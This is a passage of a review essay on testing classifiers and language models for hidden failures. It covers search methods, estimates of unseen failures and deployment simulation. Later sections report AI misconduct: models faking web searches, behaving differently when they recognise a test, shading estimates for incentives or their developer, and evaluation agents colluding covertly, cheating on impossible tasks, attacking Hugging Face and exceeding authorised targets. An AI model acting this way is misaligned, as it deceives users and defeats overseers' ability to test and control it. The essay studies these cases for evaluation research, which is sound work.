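All four methods had similar discovery ratios on the subjective-sentence and film-review datasets, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold. Facility-location search usually had the highest ratio on the other two datasets, where the classifiers were most overconfident at higher scores. For cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-certain method.

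In the conference version of their paper, Maurer and Bennette report that the least-certain method also scored higher than their search on their own utility in half the datasets, those of subjective sentences and film reviews. They explain, reasonably, that overconfidence in these datasets was greatest among the least certain inputs, so the utility was rewarding the right queries.

### Adding a reward to a distance

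The formula for W is undefined until the search finds its first mistake, because there is no nearest mistake to measure the distance to. If the tester treats that distance as infinite, every candidate that might be correct has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the search cannot rank them. If the tester sets it to zero, finding a mistake can lower the score. On the line, a first mistake at 2 with confidence 0.65 adds 1.05, but the mean distance to it is 5.125, so the utility falls from 0 to about −4.1. The tester could choose some other starting distance, but the early queries would then depend on that choice. Starting the error estimate at 1 − c does not solve this problem.

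Units are also a problem, because the reward is a pure number while the distance depends on how the tester scales the features. Suppose the search has already found a mistake at 2, and the next one could be at 3 or 11. The table shows how much each would add to the utility.

| Next mistake | Reward | Fall in mean distance | Total gain | Total gain with distances a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
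| At 3, confidence 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.625 | 3.62 | 3.06 |
| At 11, confidence 0.65 | 1.05 | 3.125 | 4.17 | 1.36 |

With the original distances, the mistake at 11 is worth more than the one at 3. Dividing every distance by ten, as if converting millimetres to centimetres, makes the mistake at 3 worth more than twice as much as the one at 11. Maurer and Bennette suggest that users could rescale the two parts to suit their priorities. A tester would have to do this deliberately, because the default balance depends on how the features happen to be scaled.

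The balance also changes during the search. After mistakes at 2 and 11, the mean distance is 2, so all later discoveries together can reduce it by at most 2. Any two further mistakes add at least 2.1 in rewards, even if they are nearly identical. The longer the search runs, the more it resembles the counting that Bansal and Weld criticised, except that confident mistakes count for more.

### Whether spreading the search helps

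Bennette, Maurer and Sisti measured how well each search spread its queries over the pool, using the mean distance from an input to the nearest query. Bansal and Weld's search, the bandit, the least-certain method and random choice all achieved about the same spread. A year later, *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) cited this result to question whether rewarding diversity has any practical value.

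The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the measure includes every query, whether or not it revealed a mistake. Two searches could spread 50 queries equally well, with one finding ten tabbies near cages and the other ten different kinds of mistake. Bansal and Weld reward spread among the mistakes, which this comparison did not measure. Their own evidence on this point is also thin, consisting mainly of photographs of the first five mistakes from each search on one dataset.

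Both papers by Bennette and colleagues propose a search with no reward for coverage. The search calculates how much an input has to change before the classifier gives it a different label, then compares this with the usual amount for inputs it labels with similar confidence. The classifier may be too confident on inputs that need an unusually small change, so the search queries these first.

After 20 queries on cats and dogs, this method had found four times as many mistakes as the confidence scores predicted, and after 50 it had still found more than twice as many. Bansal and Weld's search had a discovery ratio of about 1 on this dataset and on one of shoes, much like random choice. On a third dataset, of faces, random choice had a ratio of nearly 2 because the classifier was trained on colour photographs and tested on grey ones, which made it overconfident almost everywhere.

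Bennette and colleagues had removed black cats from the training data. The critical class in this version of the cat-and-dog experiment was "cat", so black cats labelled "dog" were not in the pool. The first mistakes the search found were mostly dogs with pale fur or on a pale background, labelled "cat". The search therefore found only one of the two failure regions that relying on colour can cause.

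The 2021 experiments included facility-location search, with 50 queries from pools of 250 inputs. On a dataset of speech sounds, the search was slow to find its first mistake, but then reached a discovery ratio of about 2. Bennette and colleagues think that the search needs a mistake to learn from, and suggest starting it with a few found by another method. On the sentences about films, where the classifier was hardly overconfident, its ratio was below 1.

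In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, a separate group, Han, Dong and Demartini, found some benefit from coverage. They trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those classes plus airplanes, giraffes and clocks. Their own search found more mistakes than Bansal and Weld's. But adding images from Bansal and Weld's search to the training data improved accuracy on the three missing classes more than adding images from their own, up to about 500 images. Han and colleagues attribute this advantage to a better balance between the missing classes.

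This is the most useful evidence for coverage in this line of research, because it measures what a developer could do with the mistakes. Finding fewer but more varied mistakes led to a better classifier. But the result comes from a single dataset in which the missing classes were entire kinds of object, and subtler failure modes would probably be harder for a search to separate.

### Searching for failures in language models

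Testing language models involves the same choice between spreading tests out and testing where the outcome is least certain. Saban compared these approaches on 18 models, using tasks from six benchmarks. For each model in turn, Saban used the other 17 models' results to cluster the tasks by which models failed them. The aim was to rank the clusters by how weak the remaining model was on them, using a small sample of tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings.

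| Tasks | Random | Most uncertain | Spread across clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Spreading the tasks across clusters worked best with 10 or 50 tasks, while choosing uncertain tasks was slightly better with 250 and clearly better with 500. This makes sense because sampling from every cluster is an advantage only until the other methods have done so too. The scoring also favours the cluster method, because it uses the same clusters to define the weaknesses to be ranked. A weakness that doesn't appear in any of the other 17 models' results would have no cluster of its own.

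ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues released in February 2026, uses a language model to write each new test instead of selecting from a fixed pool, so the search can reach questions that no benchmark contains. It looks for wrong answers of any kind and does not use the tested model's confidence, so most of the work on overconfidence has no equivalent in it.

The search starts with benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong and builds two trees of new questions from them. In the Macro tree, the program clusters the questions tried so far and picks the one nearest each cluster's center. It shows the selected questions to the question writer and asks for one on a different topic. In the Micro tree, the writer makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a quantity. The writer can run Python code and search the web to establish the correct answer, and another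 model compares that answer with the tested model's response.

To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each one the score

share of its follow-up questions that the model failed + β × √(log(visits to its parent) / visits to it).

Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has 12 visits. A question whose follow-ups failed in six of ten attempts scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A question whose follow-ups failed in one of two attempts scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the program explores that one first. The program uses a similar score to choose between the Macro and Micro trees.

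This is close to the bandit rule of Lakkaraju and colleagues, and it gives every failure the same credit. Huang and colleagues state a different goal of collecting up to a fixed number of failures for each failure mode. With a limit of five, 20 failures of one kind would count as 5, while five failures of each of four kinds would count as 20. They say this goal is hard to optimise directly, so they use it only to guide the design. Variety comes mainly from the instruction to change the topic, and a new topic may not involve a new kind of error. Conversely, if medicine doses count as a familiar topic, the search could miss the problem with pounds unless a Micro step happened to change the units.

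After the search, the program groups failures by the content of the question and a description of the error. For each group, it gives a language model a few typical failures and some at the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The language model then writes a description of the failure mode. The correct answers help prevent descriptions that are too broad, such as "makes mistakes about medicine" for a model that fails on doses in pounds but succeeds on nearly identical questions in kilograms.

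Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests from each of five benchmarks on 12 models, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. For four of them, they compared the number of groups with the number formed by failures on the original benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark groups (average size) | ProbeLLM groups (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) |
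| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) |

About 240 of Llama's failures from each source fall into groups, but ProbeLLM's failures form nearly five times as many groups. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and regrouped them, only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both.

These results suggest that the search reaches failures that the benchmarks miss, but the number of groups may overstate how many distinct failure modes it has found. The clustering method groups questions that lie close together, and the Micro step creates such clusters by writing several versions of one question. A single weakness that affects questions about chemistry, history and law could then appear as three separate modes. Generated questions may also differ from benchmark questions in style, which would put them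 in different groups even when the underlying error was the same.

Many failures belong to no group. Huang and colleagues report shares of 32 to 51 per cent across five models, with the highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two earlier automated methods left 61 and 77 per cent of Llama's failures ungrouped, compared with 37 per cent for ProbeLLM. Huang and colleagues treat a low share as a sign of clean results, although an isolated failure can still be serious.

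Human reviewers agreed with every automatic verdict they checked and judged 93.6 per cent of the reference answers correct. The remaining 6.4 per cent matter more for strong models, which make fewer real mistakes. GPT-5.2, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, failed 29 per cent of its tests. If 6.4 per cent of its tests had wrong reference answers and each one counted as a failure, they would account for about a fifth of its failures.

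ProbeLLM costs less than ten cents per test because models replace the human oracle. But it is limited to questions with a checkable answer, so a model that gives tactless advice or misleading summaries could pass every test.

Huang and colleagues also found that models with higher error rates had more groups of failures, with a correlation of 0.86. They take this as a sign that the number of groups reflects the diversity of a model's failures. But every model was given the same number of tests, so weaker models had more failures to group. More failures would tend to form more groups even if the models' weaknesses were equally varied.

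The number of groups also depends on which model writes the questions. ProbeLLM found five groups of failures for GPT-5.2 in a comparison of OpenAI's models. It found ten in another run on the same four benchmarks, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet writing the questions, although GPT-5.2's error rate was nearly the same at 32 per cent.

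## Failures that stay unknown before deployment

Some failures will remain undiscovered when the model goes into use, however well a tester chooses inputs. For example, there are at least four reasons testers could miss that the model gives wrong doses for weights in pounds.

| Why the tests miss the failure | Example | Does more coverage help? |
|---|---|---|
| The region is in the demand set but rare | One logged question in 10,000 uses pounds | Yes, but it may take a great many tests |
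| The region lies outside the demand set | The log comes from a country that uses kilograms | Only if someone widens the demand set |
| The grader does not recognise the failure | A test uses pounds, and the grader accepts the wrong dose | No |
| The failure arises only in long interactions or among several agents | One agent passes on "150" without a unit, and another reads it as kilograms | Only if the tests include such interactions |

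A complete cover of all possible inputs would guarantee that at least one test lands in every large enough failure region, but people could still miss the failures.

### How many tests a rare region needs

If a share p of requests falls in a failure region, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a region that contains one in every 10,000 requests, that probability falls to 5 per cent after about 30,000 tests.

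| Share of requests in the region | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance that 3,000 tests hit it | Failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.3% | 10 |

A developer who runs 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million uses, and that failure will then occur about ten times in ten million uses. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does.

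A tester who suspects where the failures are can use far fewer tests than random sampling requires. Suppose one question in 100 mentions a body weight, and one in 10,000 gives it in pounds. Pounds then appear in one in 100 of the body-weight questions, so about 300 tests drawn from that group have a 95 per cent chance of including one. But if the tester has no idea which group to examine, dividing the questions into 100 equal groups and running 300 tests in each takes 30,000 tests, the same as sampling at random.

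### Estimating what the tests have not shown

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a sample has missed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied their methods to software fuzzing, the automatic generation of huge numbers of test inputs. A species can be anything that a test may reveal, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of mutants in mutation testing. For an AI model, failure modes are the natural choice.

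The Good-Turing estimator, which according to *STADS* goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next test will show something new:

estimated chance of a new mode = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of modes that appeared exactly once. If 1,000 random tests show five modes exactly once, the estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. To see why, pick any of the 1,000 tests and imagine that it came last. It would have shown a new mode only if its mode appeared in no other test, and that is true of five tests out of 1,000.

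The 0.5 per cent is the combined frequency of all the unseen modes. It could come from one mode that affects one request in 200, or from 500 modes that each affect one in 100,000. The estimate is also rough, since a count of five could easily have been two or nine by chance.

Ecologists can extrapolate as well. If f₂ modes appeared exactly twice, the estimated chance of a new mode after m further tests is

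(f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]^(m + 1).

If f₁ = 5 and f₂ = 3, another 1,000 tests lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.15 per cent. A developer could use this to judge whether another round of testing is worth the money.

If the tests reveal no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. The limit for failure-free random tests is more cautious, at about 0.3 per cent for 1,000 tests. *STADS* avoids the problem by counting species of all program behaviour, not just failures. Since no error has appeared so far, the first one would belong to a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance of an error. This works for crashes, which look different from normal behaviour. But a wrong dose looks much like a right one, so a tester who sorts answers by appearance would put both in the same species, and the bound would no longer hold.

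Capture-recapture estimates the total number of failure modes from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one search finds 40 modes and an independent search finds 30, with 10 in common. The first search found a third of the second search's modes, which suggests that it found about a third of all modes. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. Together the searches found 60 different modes, which leaves an estimated 60 unseen.

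That calculation assumes that neither search influenced the other, that the model stayed the same, and that testers can tell when both searches have found the same mode. It also assumes that the modes are about equally easy to find, which is probably the least realistic condition. Suppose there are 210 modes, of which ten are obvious and 200 are hard to find. Both searches find all the obvious ones, the first also finds 30 hard ones, and the second finds 20. By chance, about three hard modes will be on both lists. The overlap is then 13 and the estimate is 92, less than half the true number.

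Two searches that cover different areas cause the opposite error, an overestimate. ProbeLLM's failures rarely fell into the same groups as failures from fixed benchmarks, so the formula would give a very large and probably inflated total.

Good-Turing also requires each test to be an independent draw from the same source. Adaptive searches such as that of Huang and colleagues violate this because they use earlier results to choose later tests. Suppose such a search finds five modes once each, then tries a variant of each failing question, and every variant produces the same failure as its original. No mode now appears exactly once, so the estimate drops from 0.5 per cent to zero, although the variants provide no information about any other mode. A search that keeps changing the topic can inflate the estimate instead. Anyone who wants both failures and an estimate should reserve part of the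 testing budget for random tests.

Neither method can account for changes in use. If the dosing service opens in a country where people weigh themselves in pounds, a failure mode that was absent from every earlier sample may affect most questions. Retraining the model can also remove some modes and create others.

### Forecasting a behaviour before it appears

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that passes once may still fail on one attempt in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but if 10,000 people each send such a prompt, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them sees the behaviour.

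Their method forecasts how dangerous the worst prompts will be in a much larger collection.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small sample.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each p to the score −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

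A straight line here means −log p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001, then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the pattern continues, p will be about 0.006 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets on Claude models from 2024. The alternative method in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

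| Quantity | Error from the top ten | Error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold (1,000 sampled) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (1,000 sampled) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. Underestimates are more worrying for a developer than overestimates, because they make a model look safer than it is.

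Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and checked them for useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The method only works for a behaviour that someone has already thought of and can recognise in an output. It also relies on risk rising smoothly from the tested prompts to the untested ones. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that raises the elicitation probability from almost zero to one. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 2 per cent chance of including that phrase. If the phrase is missing, the jump can't be predicted from the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small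 to capture the extremes. They also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model, though real attackers would.

### Tests drawn from real requests

A developer can take the demand set from what users asked the previous model instead of guessing what they will ask the new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked a random user message in each conversation, deleted everything after it and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and AI graders to measure how often 20 known kinds occurred. After each release, they used the same graders to measure how often those kinds occurred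 in actual use.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84 per cent of cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test set, a collection of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, covers only some of these kinds. For those, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual set 54 per cent.

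Predicted and actual frequencies had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which alone would produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each frequency would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

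The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test input for a model that uses tools therefore has to include the state of those tools as well as the conversation text.

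Rare failures are hard to find even in real requests. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT traffic. A failure just below that threshold could still happen almost 300 times in ten million conversations. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of containing it. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, much as DeepEST does.

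The demand set also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. Because it is drawn from past conversations, it cannot include requests that people will make only once a model has new abilities. Adding more old conversations does not fill these gaps. A better method of choosing among them may not help either, since facility location predicted missing groups of benchmarks no better than random choice in most of Smola's tests.

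Researchers outside the company can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Small teams often have neither logs nor public data that resemble their product. The developers Lee and Kahng interviewed revised their instructions after each surprise from real use and tested again, a cycle they described as never-ending.

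### When a model recognises a test

A test can match real requests in topic, length and difficulty and still look like a test. If the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, adding more recognisable tests will not reveal how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. The failure region is then, in effect, outside the demand set, because it contains only inputs that look like real use.

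Current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, which is a strong argument for drawing tests from real requests.

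Developers commonly measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which shows that this count can mislead. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6.

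Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it silently recognises a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they used to read internal activity could reliably predict whether the symbol would appear. In one setting, the symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU questions, 14.8 per cent of replies to real WildChat conversations and 5 per cent of replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The symbol seems to have depended on whether a prompt looked like an exam question, so even this artificial signal fails to mark many test prompts.

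It is harder to establish how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes affected open models' answers only slightly, if at all. Researchers have also altered the internal activity associated with test awareness and found that models then refused fewer harmful requests. The models may have refused before because they recognised a test, but this result does not establish that.

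*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) shows why that conclusion may be wrong. Feng and colleagues fixed the activity of 5,000 neurons associated with mentions of testing. Across several open models and benchmarks, such mentions had appeared in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of responses, and afterwards they appeared in at most 1.4 per cent. In QwQ-32B, one of these models, refusals fell too, but the loss of the mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of that fall. The same neurons also make the model more likely to refuse. When Feng and colleagues left that part of their effect intact, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing stayed rare. Much of the change in refusals may therefore be a side effect of the intervention.

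Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo Research, another evaluator, took a similar view of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to *Transformer*, it said low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of its higher rate of test awareness.

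### Failures that the grader passes

Even a test in the right place is useless if nobody recognises the failure. If a grader catches half of the wrong doses, it takes about 60,000 tests instead of 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of recording a failure in a region that receives one request in 10,000. If the grader makes the same mistake with pounds as the model, the failure will go unrecorded however many tests are run.

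False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 100 of a million responses, and the grader catches them all but also wrongly flags one correct response in 1,000. People then have to check about 1,100 flagged responses to find 100 failures. A grader that flags fewer responses would reduce the work but probably miss some of the failures.

Some failures do not show up in any single answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one example, the donation would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered this to 36 million, while a summary of its reasoning repeatedly described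 the estimate as honest.

A grader who sees only the answer has no reason to reject an answer of 36 million, since nobody knows the true number. Betley and colleagues found the bias by reversing the donation rule and comparing many answers to the two versions. They found a similar bias in answers to a more realistic question about the chance that an AI investment bubble will burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI.

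The tests in recent Claude model cards, the documents that report a model's safety results, had missed these failures of honesty. Thousands more questions like the giraffe one would not have revealed them if graders had checked each answer separately. The tester needs pairs of prompts that differ only in something that should not affect the answer, and to write them, the tester must already suspect what might affect it. A similar method could help with doses. Even a grader who does not know the right dose can see that something is wrong if the answer changes when the same weight is given in pounds.

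People can also change their minds about what counts as a failure. Lee and Kahng cite research on "criteria drift", in which users' standards shift as they see more outputs. An answer that passed in January may fail by June's standards, so a team that keeps old answers can find new failures by grading them again.

### Long interactions and groups of agents

Most test sets in the coverage studies contain single inputs, but many people now use models in long conversations or give them tasks with hundreds of steps. If a user can continue in five meaningfully different ways at each of 20 points, there are about 95 trillion possible conversations. Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. However, those estimates concern known misbehaviour in ordinary chats and could still miss a failure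 that takes many steps to develop.

Agents that can communicate can fail in still more ways, because each agent's messages become inputs to the others. The clearest example so far is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

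Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They mostly tried to find out how the evaluation was scored. METR concludes that the agents cooperated to reach milestones that none could have reached alone. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The data also lacked some of the studied agents' communication.

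METR does not discuss the incident in terms of coverage, but one interpretation is that the incident exposed a gap in what OpenAI counted as an input. A list of every task would have described what each agent was supposed to receive, but not messages from other agents, because OpenAI believed there would be none. On this reading, testing a single agent on more tasks would probably not have revealed the attack. A test would have needed many agents, a channel between them and some impossible tasks. Covering even every pair of agents would have been hard, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs.

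The incident also happened during testing, before any release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A developer who tests only models slated for release would not have examined the prototype. The evaluation itself also gave the agents an opportunity to do harm.

OpenAI has since built a test based on the incident, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a failure mode OpenAI now knows about, but other unforeseen combinations of agents and tools could cause different failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed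 failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.
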